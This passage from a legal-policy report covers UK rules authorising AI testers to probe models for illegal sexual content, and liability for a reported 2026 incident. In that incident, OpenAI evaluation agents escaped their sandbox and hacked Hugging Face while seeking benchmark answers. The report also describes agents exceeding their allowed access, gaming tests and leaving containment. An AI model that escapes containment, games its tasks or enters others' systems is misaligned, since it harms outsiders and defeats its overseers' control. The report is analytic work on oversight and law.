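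All of this is optional. Section 111 does not require ministers to impose any oversight or safeguards, although Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the measure through the Lords, promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Parallel Parliament). It also does not mention an appeal for rejected applicants, a deadline for decisions or a public list of testers. A rejected applicant might have to ask a court to review the decision, which is slow and expensive.

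Testers also need to know what happens if they break a condition, perhaps by leaving test images on an unapproved laptop. The regulations could keep the defence in place and impose a fine, or they could make compliance part of the defence, so that the same mistake would expose the tester to prosecution for possessing the images. The UK government described the possible fine as a way to deal with authorised testers who seriously failed to comply, which suggests that it wanted a lesser penalty to be available. But it had not decided whether to create the offence that would carry the fine, and it did not rule out prosecution under the older laws.

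### Which offences the defence can cover

Section 112 contains separate lists for England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. The longest is for England and Wales.

| Subject | Offences in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs of children, including realistic AI images | Making, distributing, showing or possessing them |
| Other prohibited images of children, such as drawings | Possessing them |
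| Tools and advice | Making, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator; possessing a "paedophile manual" |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Intimate images of adults | Sharing them; creating fake ones; asking someone else to create them |
| Obscene or indecent material in general | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

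The bill originally allowed ministers to authorise testing only for CSAM. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming children. The scheme can therefore apply to a chatbot that produces only text. A tester who gets it to write advice on abusing a child and saves the answer may possess a paedophile manual.

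The lists for the other parts of the UK differ. Scotland's includes disclosing an intimate image but not creating a fake one, and Northern Ireland's has no offence specifically about intimate images of adults. A gap matters only if local law makes the conduct a crime, but a company with staff in London and Belfast would have to check both lists. UK ministers must consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice before making regulations on devolved matters.

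Even the English list omits two offences that the same Act creates, concerning pornographic images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity involving someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. Neither offence was in force when the Act passed, and both allow a defence of legitimate reason, so adding them is not urgent. Ministers can also amend the lists by regulations under section 112, again with the approval of both Houses.

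None of the lists includes computer misuse, terrorism or weapons offences, so an authorisation would not protect a tester who broke into a server to reach a model, or one who collected usable instructions for an attack. Ministers might try to add such offences, because the wording of the amending power does not confine it to sexual material. However, the two sections appear under a heading about obscenity offences, and the UK government justified the power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. Using the power to protect testing for bomb instructions would invite a legal challenge, so a new Act would be safer.

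The defences can also answer only criminal charges, so they do not affect civil claims or account suspensions.

### Why nobody could use the defence by December 2026

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. Those provisions included sections 111 and 112. Their commencement gave ministers the power to make regulations, but it did not give testers anything they could use in court.

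For a tester to have a defence, ministers must draft regulations, both Houses must approve them, and they must come into force. The Secretary of State must then authorise the tester, who must keep to the terms of the authorisation. No draft regulations, public consultation on them or first authorisation were publicly known by early December 2026, more than five months after the power came into force. A British developer that deliberately produced an illegal image in a test that month was therefore in much the same legal position as before the Act, and a later authorisation might not excuse the test.

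Some preparation may have happened in private. When ministers announced the measure on 12 November 2025, they promised to bring together a group of experts in AI and child safety to design the safeguards. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) lists the group's tasks as protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting researchers' wellbeing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, was to help the Home Office consult industry, child safety organisations, police and academics.

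### The new offence for image generators

The same Act creates a separate offence, whose defences are easy to confuse with the testing defence. Under sections 72 to 74, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The term means anything made or adapted for use in creating abuse images, including a program, a service or information in electronic form.

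The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is meant to target people who optimise ordinary models for abuse, for instance by training them on pictures of a particular child. A developer that releases a general image model has not made it for that use, so the factsheet's assurance seems right for ordinary products.

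A tester might retrain a downloadable model to produce abuse images in order to learn how easily offenders could strip its safeguards. That looks like adapting the model for the use the law forbids, whatever the tester's motive. A prosecutor might even argue that a saved prompt is a generator if somebody wrote it to get abuse images out of a mainstream product, because the prompt is information in electronic form. That would stretch the ordinary meaning of "generator", but a developer should include its collection of attack prompts when it applies for authorisation.

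Several defences are written directly into the offence and will not depend on regulations under section 111. The accused must prove that one of them applies:

- They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
- They belonged to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, Britain's main intelligence agencies, and acted for the agency's purposes.
- They worked for Ofcom or assisted it, and acted for the purposes of its online safety functions.

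People also have a defence if they received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was.

A developer's red team could plausibly claim to be preventing crime. The defence's wording is less strict than that of the similar exception in the 1978 Act, which requires that making the image was *necessary* for that purpose. But the defence covers only the generator. If the tester uses it to produce an indecent image, the 1978 Act and its stricter exception apply. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have defences under both Acts, as the UK government notes, so they need section 111 less than companies do. A firm that Ofcom hires for a test could use Ofcom's defence to a generator charge, but a firm that tests its own product to avoid trouble with Ofcom probably could not.

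The generator offence was not yet in force in the official text of 25 August 2026. Until ministers bring it into force, possessing such a model is not a crime in itself, though making an image with it is. Anyone planning a test should check whether they have done so.

### Why ministers left the details for later

The UK government argued that Parliament should establish the principle that an authorised person may test for prohibited material, and leave the technical conditions to ministers. AI changes quickly, so conditions fixed in an Act could soon be out of date. The people who need authorisation will change too, and a delay in approving a new tester could leave dangerous models unexamined. The government compared naming a tester to a "contractual or regulatory process", which does not need a vote in Parliament.

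This is a good reason to keep the rules for secure computers or deleting images out of an Act, but a weaker reason to omit basic protections, such as a right of appeal, that do not depend on the technology. The promised speed must also be weighed against the months in which no tester had any protection. But a badly drafted defence to making abuse images could do serious harm, so a slow start is easier to justify here than for most regulations.

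Peers raised little objection to this approach when they considered the amendments on 27 November 2025. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, supported the defence as long as the people who could use it "remain strictly authorised by the Secretary of State" (Parallel Parliament). He asked the minister, Lord Hanson, to explain at some point how the scheme would work, and Hanson promised him a fuller briefing. Baroness Doocey, for the Liberal Democrats, welcomed the arrangements for applying the rules across all four nations. Much of the later argument was about whether the measure went far enough.

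The IWF also supported the change, which its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The charity has a direct interest, since ministers had named it as a likely tester, but it also knows the material better than almost anyone. Its figures, which ministers used to make their case, show that reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. But one report can cover a web page with many images, and the total number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, while the number in the most serious category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The figures are therefore better evidence that the material became more extreme than that its volume grew.

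### Should testing be compulsory?

An authorised company could still choose not to test. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said testing "cannot be optional" and called for AI developers to be required to use the new provision, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025).

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, tried to add a duty to the bill. Her first attempt, amendment 266, would have required online services, including generative AI models, to assess the risk that people could use them to create abuse images (Parallel Parliament). A service that found a risk would have had to agree steps to reduce it with Ofcom or, if the service was outside the Online Safety Act, with the National Crime Agency. Services outside the Act that failed to do so could have faced a penalty of up to £18 million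 or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. She withdrew the amendment after the debate in November.

Kidron returned on 2 March 2026 with amendment 209, which added deadlines. Companies under the Online Safety Act would have to report a risk to Ofcom within two working days (UK Parliament) and reduce it within 14 days. Hansard's record of the debate, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), shows Kidron telling the House that the government's testing defence was "permission, not obligation". Another sponsor pointed out that the new generator offence would catch models built for abuse but not general models that users could jailbreak into producing the same images. One peer added that a legal duty to assess the risk would help groups of parents sue companies for damages.

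Lord Hanson had argued in November that such a duty would put "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency, and would duplicate the Online Safety Act. In March he asked Kidron to withdraw her amendment and consider a new government amendment that would bring more AI services under that Act. She replied that officials had told her the government's amendment would cover only chatbots. Another speaker supported her aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did a superficial one. Peers rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

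Kidron was right that permission alone does little about a company that would rather not know what its model can do. Her proposal was also easier to combine with the testing defence than the NSPCC's. Her Amendment 209 required a risk assessment, which a company could base partly on lawful indirect tests. The NSPCC's duty to use the defence itself would require every developer to be authorised, but AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the government expects to authorise only a "small number of organisations". Ministers would have to either authorise far more companies, and accept the greater risk of leaks, or let a few authorised bodies test everyone else's models.

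AISI has also published a safety protocol with Thorn. It gives general guidance to developers and to websites that host models, covering safer model design, ways for hosting sites to monitor and restrict misuse, and unsolved problems such as reliably finding CSAM in training data. The protocol is meant to help companies act on test results, but it does not set the conditions that authorised testers will have to meet, and following it is not a defence to a criminal charge.

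AISI also warns that checks before release cannot prevent all misuse, particularly when offenders can download a model and run it on their own computers. An offender may retrain a model that passed every test. Authorised testers could study how easily this can be done, but they could not recall copies already in circulation.

### Test B for three different testers

In test B, somebody checks whether an image model can produce illegal sexual images. Suppose the regulations are in force and work broadly as ministers have described.

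Suppose an engineer at a London developer wants to test a model before release. The company applies, and the Secretary of State authorises it on conditions that might include an isolated computer, a list of staff and a date for deleting any images the model produces. The engineer can then ask the model directly for abuse images, show a result to a listed colleague and repeat the test after a fix. Direct testing would give the company evidence that indirect tests cannot.

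The engineer should first check whether the authorisation covers employees or only the company. If the regulations leave that unclear, the company might have a defence while the person who typed the prompts does not. If the model runs on the parent company's servers in Virginia, American federal law may treat the same test as producing and distributing illegal images, and a British minister's authorisation is no defence under that law.

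An analyst at a charity such as the IWF may want to examine a model that offenders have adapted and shared on a hidden forum. This fits the investigative purpose in section 111, and the defence could cover both possessing the model and making images with it. The defence would not require the offenders' permission.

Testing a commercial image generator on the provider's servers would be harder. Section 111 does not oblige a provider to give authorised testers access, and an authorisation does not override the Computer Misuse Act or the provider's terms. The analyst would therefore need the provider's cooperation. A provider that agreed to let its servers produce illegal images would want to be sure the authorisation protected it too.

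An unaffiliated academic could legally receive an authorisation, because section 111 does not require testers to belong to an organisation. In practice their chances look poor, because ministers have talked about developers and charities, and a lone researcher would struggle to pay for secure equipment, wellbeing support and whatever fee the scheme charges.

Without authorisation, an academic who made the images at home with a downloaded model would still be committing a crime, however good the research. The academic could instead ask an authorised charity to run the test, if the conditions of its authorisation allow it to work for other people, or use indirect methods that produce no illegal image.

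## When a test reaches someone else's systems

A company that has every permission it needs to test its own model can still break into someone else's computers during the test. This happened in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and did not know about it.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

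OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could carry out cyberattacks. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. OpenAI calls this routine testing in its technical report of 26 August. The exercise as planned needed no outsider's permission because the company was testing its own models in its own research environment.

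The agents got out of that environment. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the exercises online instead of solving them, and Hugging Face was a likely source. The agents reached the internet from 8 July, used login details that other people had left exposed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, which cites the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

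Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's staff to investigate the test. On 20 July they connected it to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public the following day.

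OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and they shut the service down. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.

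OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant it was that the agents were communicating with each other. The outside review by METR and Redwood does not settle who should have acted sooner, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

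The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking benchmarks. The agents also stored files in a user's account on another, unnamed service, and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. None of these people had agreed to take part in a test.

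### Incidents at other companies

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* also names Google.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Because the evaluations were misconfigured, a negligence claim against Anthropic could be easier to make than one against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A claimant can point to a setting that a person got wrong, whereas OpenAI can say that its agents used software flaws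 that nobody knew about.

OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK, which cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The state's allegations include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack.

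### Who can commit a crime when an agent breaks in?

Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, because the law does not treat software as a person. They have to find a human or a company that committed the offence.

The main hacking offences in the United States and Britain depend on what the accused intended. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into practice targets, and OpenAI could authorise those attacks. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the prosecution would not have to show that the staff had a particular computer in mind. Even so, it is hard to see who committed the offence unless somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to go further, or knew that they were doing so and let them continue.

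In both countries, the hacking offences that mention recklessness concern the harm that follows a deliberate intrusion, so they do not cover someone who carelessly releases an agent.

Deliberate ignorance is a better argument for the prosecution. Courts in both countries can treat a person as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and chose not to find out. A manager who suspected that agents were attacking outsiders, and told staff not to check the logs, could be in serious legal trouble. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important, but poor monitoring alone does not show that anyone was avoiding the truth.

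Prosecuting the company still requires a guilty human. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. In England, somebody sufficiently senior must usually have committed the offence. An AI agent is not an employee, so there may be no human crime to attribute to the company. Some American courts have combined what several employees knew and treated it as the company's knowledge. A prosecutor might try this with the team that noticed the internet access in May and the staff who handled the June alert. But courts have been much less willing to combine several innocent people's thoughts into an intent to commit a crime.

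### Two readings of English law

Two law firms analysed the incident under English law in briefings on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. Their analyses were hypothetical, because the attack was not on a British company, and both firms wrote before all the facts were known.

| Question | Mondaq, longer briefing | Mondaq, shorter briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Computer Misuse Act apply? | Yes, if the offence happens in the UK, but nobody has tested how the operator's knowledge and intent fit | Probably not, because it refers to a "person" and an AI system is not one |
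| Could the victim sue the developer? | Yes, on familiar principles of duty, breach and causation | Perhaps, but it is unclear whether the developer owed a duty or could have foreseen the harm |
| Is this a data protection matter? | Yes, if the attack affected personal data | Probably not, on the information available at the time |

The longer briefing's reading of the hacking offences is better, because section 3 of the Act expressly covers "causing an act to be done". Blaming the software would therefore not help a criminal who uses an agent to steal from a bank's customers.

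The longer briefing also raises vicarious liability, which holds an employer responsible for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of their work, even if the employer knew nothing about them. If this were extended to AI agents, the victim would not have to prove what any human knew. The briefing calls the point untested. This would be a large step for a court, because vicarious liability normally depends on a wrong by somebody who could be sued in their own right, and an AI agent cannot be sued.

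Whether the incident was a personal data breach depends on what was in the data. The shorter briefing treats it only as unauthorised access to a system, but Hugging Face had not finished its assessment at that stage. If the five datasets contained only benchmark material, the briefing was probably right about this incident. A future incident could easily involve personal data, such as a hospital's records.

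### Claims that do not need intent

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and caused foreseeable harm, but not that anyone meant to attack it. The decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after responders found that an internal service had been taken over, would be useful evidence. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the problem it knew about, and that the agents then used a different, undiscovered flaw.

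Negligence has other limits. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, such as the cost of investigating an attack, if the claimant has suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any award because the agents exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's own dataset software. That argument has some legal basis, but the court might be unsympathetic because OpenAI's own agents broke in.

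Data protection law puts many of the immediate duties on the victim. Under the British and European rules, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or disclosure, so it can occur without a human attacker. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. It may also face questions about its own security, as Mondaq's longer briefing explains. People whose data leaked could seek compensation from it, and it would have to prove that it was not responsible. They might also claim against the developer, but would need to persuade a court that the developer had become responsible for data its agents took without its knowledge.

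The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. Whether a break-in during testing counts as serious depends on its consequences. The European Commission could enforce this duty only from 2 August 2026, so penalties are available for later incidents but not for the July attack.

### How developers and contractors divide the cost

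Developers often hire specialist firms to run security tests. Suppose a developer supplies a model with its safeguards off, a contractor builds the test environment, and an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The hospital has no contract with either company, but it can still sue whichever of them was careless, or both.

The contract between the developer and the testing firm determines which of them bears the cost of any harm. It should specify who checks that the environment is isolated, who watches the agents, who can stop a run and who must warn outsiders if something goes wrong. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can shift the cost from one company to the other, and a liability cap can limit the amount shifted. But an indemnity is worth only what the company that gives it can pay. A small testing firm may promise to cover everything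 and then go bankrupt, leaving the developer to pay the hospital.

A company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence, but it remains liable for its own. A developer that knew its model had escaped before, and did not tell the contractor, would be a likely defendant. American courts also make an exception for unusually dangerous work, and a claimant could argue that running an unrestricted hacking model on a machine with any route to the internet qualifies.

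A contract cannot transfer criminal guilt. If a contractor's employee sees an agent attacking the hospital and leaves it running to collect better data, the developer's instructions would not excuse them. The contractor should therefore ask in writing about earlier escapes before accepting the work, and make sure its own staff can stop the test without the developer's approval.

### After the first escape

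In July, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" but said it expected such events to "become more commonplace" as models improved. The shorter Mondaq briefing discusses whether this changes the law for later testers. A negligence claim over the first escape fails if nobody could have foreseen it, but later testers cannot make that argument once the first escape is public.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models that it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint is one side's case, and no court has accepted it, but OpenAI's own timeline supports part of it. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May, so it could reasonably have expected them to do so again, even if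 it could not have predicted which flaw they would use or whose systems they would enter.

Foreseeability should be fairly easy to prove for later tests, whether OpenAI or another large developer runs them. OpenAI wrote in its report that the lessons apply to the whole industry, and every large developer has had the chance to read it. A developer that runs a similar test today should have outside monitoring and an automatic way to stop a run, and it needs a good explanation if it lacks either. Publishing a candid incident report therefore raises the standard of care for both the publisher and its competitors, so lawyers may advise companies to say less. That would be bad for safety, and regulators should consider this when deciding how to treat companies that report voluntarily.

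Criminal law changes less, because knowing that something might happen is different from intending it. English juries may infer that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew it, but an escape in one test run is nowhere near that likely. A prosecutor might argue that some escape is almost inevitable over millions of runs, but this would turn a known rate of accidents into an intention to cause each one, and courts do not normally treat drivers or factory owners that way.

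Knowledge gained *during* a test puts the tester at much greater legal risk. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If no human saw the alert, nobody knew that the agent was outside, but anyone who saw it and let the run continue could no longer claim ignorance, and a prosecutor could try to infer that they accepted the further access. The on-call staff who let the June run continue were safer because, by OpenAI's account, the activity they had linked to it was inside the company's own network.

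### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The FBI declined to comment on the case in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No criminal charge against OpenAI or any of its staff was publicly known by early December.

State attorneys general were the first to act, mostly under consumer protection law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the company's safety controls had violated the state's rules, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. A coalition of 15 states demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened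 a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September.

In September, US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The same month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Neither inquiry had produced a public finding against OpenAI over the attack by early December.

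The first known lawsuit over the incident came from a nonprofit that the agents had not attacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, seeking a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit".

LASST's case faces two difficulties. First, it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes sue on that basis, so the argument is credible. Second, LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute, which covers people who knowingly access computers without permission.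 The court may therefore have to decide whether a company knowingly does what its AI agents do. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, argues that the law should still apply when an AI system carried out the act.

California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids most of this problem because neither of its claims depends on proving that somebody at OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face. The state alleges unfair competition, partly on the grounds that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it tested its models, and public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with the rights of a community. It seeks changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

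The nuisance claim looks harder to win than the claim about misleading statements. A public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and the July attack directly affected one company and a few users of other services. California argues that unsafe testing puts everyone who uses the internet at risk. That is a serious argument about future attacks, but a court may want more than risk before it calls a company's research a nuisance.

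OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California disputes this, accusing OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Other developers have had similar accidents, which may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's standard, but courts can find that a whole industry was careless.

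Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company did not have the time or resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. No settlement between the two companies was publicly known by early December 2026, and no court had ruled on either lawsuit.

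## Accrediting testers inside and outside companies

On 9 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California's governor signed two laws about who may check AI systems. Illinois already had a law requiring outside audits, and a New York senator wanted his state to accredit the auditors. Developers were also giving selected outsiders access to abilities that ordinary customers could not use. All of these arrangements give some people a recognised status, but that status almost never brings legal protection. An accredited auditor who makes an illegal image or enters a stranger's server commits the same crime as anyone else.

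### What a tester gains from being named in advance

Under a conduct-based defence like Belgium's, testers cannot be certain they were protected until a prosecutor or court has examined what they did. Many researchers can accept this uncertainty when testing for an ordinary software flaw, but it is much harder to accept when the test produces CSAM and the sentence could be years in prison. A written authorisation from a public body settles the question before testing begins. It also lets a company give its staff clear instructions and gives an insurer something definite to insure.

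A register of authorised testers would also help the police, who learn little by asking suspects whether they are genuine testers but could look up a name in minutes. The register would show who was authorised and when, but not why they acted, so someone would still have to read the logs.

An authority that accredits testers can set conditions and enforce them before anything goes wrong. It can inspect a tester's isolated computer, check that the tester has deleted last month's images, and suspend testers who have not. A court considering a defence afterwards can only decide whether the person is guilty, and by then a stolen archive of abuse images may be circulating.

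Naming people in advance also makes someone answerable. When an alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, they let the run continue. An accreditation scheme could require every test to have one person who sees all the alerts and can end the run. That might not have stopped the July attack, but it would have been clear whose decision it was to continue.

### What existing schemes give their members

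The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, runs a scheme for penetration testers called CHECK. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes it as a standard for tests of central government, public bodies and critical national infrastructure. Companies that join must also put forward particular people. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard*, one person is responsible for the company's CHECK work overall and another for the technical side. Each test has a primary team leader, who is accountable for it and whom the customer can contact throughout.

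The Cyber Scheme (2025), which runs some of the qualifying exams, lists what else a company needs. All its testers must hold security clearance, which involves government background checks. At least one team leader must have a senior professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, and the proposed leader must supply two recent test reports. The computers that hold customers' data need their own security certificate. CREST, an industry body, offers other exams that count towards CHECK status.

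None of this replaces the customer's consent under the Computer Misuse Act. If a CHECK company tested a hospital's systems without the hospital's consent, its CHECK membership would be no defence.

Under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018, selling penetration testing without a licence is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to S$50,000. Licensees' senior staff must be fit and proper people, and the business must keep records of its jobs. A company that tests only its own systems does not need a licence. A licensed tester can still be charged with unauthorised access if the computer's owner did not agree to the test.

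The European Union's rules for financial firms come closest to compulsory red teaming. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected firms to have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems, normally every three years. Article 27 requires outside testers to have proven expertise, to hold a certificate or follow a formal code of conduct, and to carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. DORA does not excuse a tester who goes beyond what the firm agreed to, or who enters a supplier's system without the supplier's consent.

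Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives "vetted researchers" a legal right to obtain non-public data from very large online platforms for research on systemic risks. A national regulator approves them for a particular project. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Having a regulator choose the researchers, rather than the platform, would be a considerable improvement for people who study AI models. But a right to receive data is not a defence to a criminal charge, and the Act does not create one.

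### The choices a new scheme would have to make

A scheme that did confer a defence could borrow a good deal from these.

**Individuals or organisations.** An organisation can pay for secure equipment and a fine, but the individual who types the prompts could go to prison. CHECK approves both the company and named people within it. An AI scheme should do the same, and its defence should expressly cover those named people. It should also let one person apply as a business, or it will exclude independent testers without considering their skills.

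Only a legislature, or a body acting under its legislation, can remove criminal liability, but neither has to judge technical competence itself. In the CHECK scheme, separate bodies set the exams, the UK Cyber Security Council awards the professional title, and the NCSC admits companies. Ministers could likewise rely on an expert assessor to judge competence and make the legal decision themselves. A developer should not have the final say over who tests its product, just as companies do not license their own auditors.

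An authorisation should name the offences, models and dates it covers, and it should match the tester's skills. According to CREST, a CHECK team leader who wants to work in two disciplines must have passed an exam in each. Someone skilled at breaking into networks may not know how to handle abuse images safely, or how to tell whether a chatbot's recipe for a pathogen would work.

**Training, vetting and insurance.** Security clearance makes sense for testers who see government secrets, and a scheme for testing abuse images should at least require a criminal records check. Other entry rules can be self-defeating. CHECK requires two sample reports from tests done under a company name, which is reasonable for an established trade but would exclude many people who have only tested chatbots from home. Insurance is most useful when an agent might damage a stranger's computer, because it can compensate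 the victim. But insurers do not normally cover deliberate crimes, so testers would still need a legal defence.

California's new law on AI auditors requires them to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. That is sensible for an audit of a company's paperwork, but in a test for CSAM it would keep illegal images on a server for a decade. A scheme for testing for illegal outputs should require testers to delete the images and record only the time of each test, the model version, the number of failures and who saw them. The prompts are harder to handle because they are evidence of what the tester did, but would also show anyone who stole them how to produce the same material. They probably belong in a separate, encrypted log.

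A CHECK team leader can lose that status over badly written reports, according to *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* by Pen Test Partners, a vendor whose own staff have to meet these standards. For AI testers the consequences would be more serious, because losing a status that carries a legal defence could make their next test a crime. A leak justifies suspending a tester immediately and holding a hearing afterwards, but a late form does not. Any loss of status should apply only to future tests, and the tester should be able to appeal to somebody whom the developer does not influence. Otherwise an embarrassed company could keep complaining until its critic lost the right to work.

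### Internal testers

Employees can examine a model before release, switch off its filters, read its logs and ask a colleague to fix what they find. Outsiders can rarely do all of that. But the employer decides which models its employees test, how long they get and whether anyone else hears about the results. Accrediting employees on skill alone would not reduce the employer's control over these decisions.

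DORA's rules on internal testers are the best model here. A financial firm needs its regulator's approval to use them, and the regulator must check that the firm has given them enough resources and avoided conflicts of interest. The firm must still use outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must use only outside testers. An AI developer could run most of its own tests for illegal images under an authorisation that required an outside team to repeat some of them. This would be cheaper than outsourcing every test, and would show whether the company's own team was missing failures or testing too gently.

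Employees also need a way to report a danger that their employer wants to ignore. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state's emergency agency or attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting process and give monthly updates to the person who used it. The Act sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as Connecticut's, so a tester whose manager suppresses a report on abuse images would normally need to rely on another law. A condition of the company's authorisation could give staff the right to report such failures to the authority.

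An internal tester's accreditation should end when their job does. A former employee with test images on a laptop would then have no defence, so the company has good reason to recover the equipment on the last day.

### External testers

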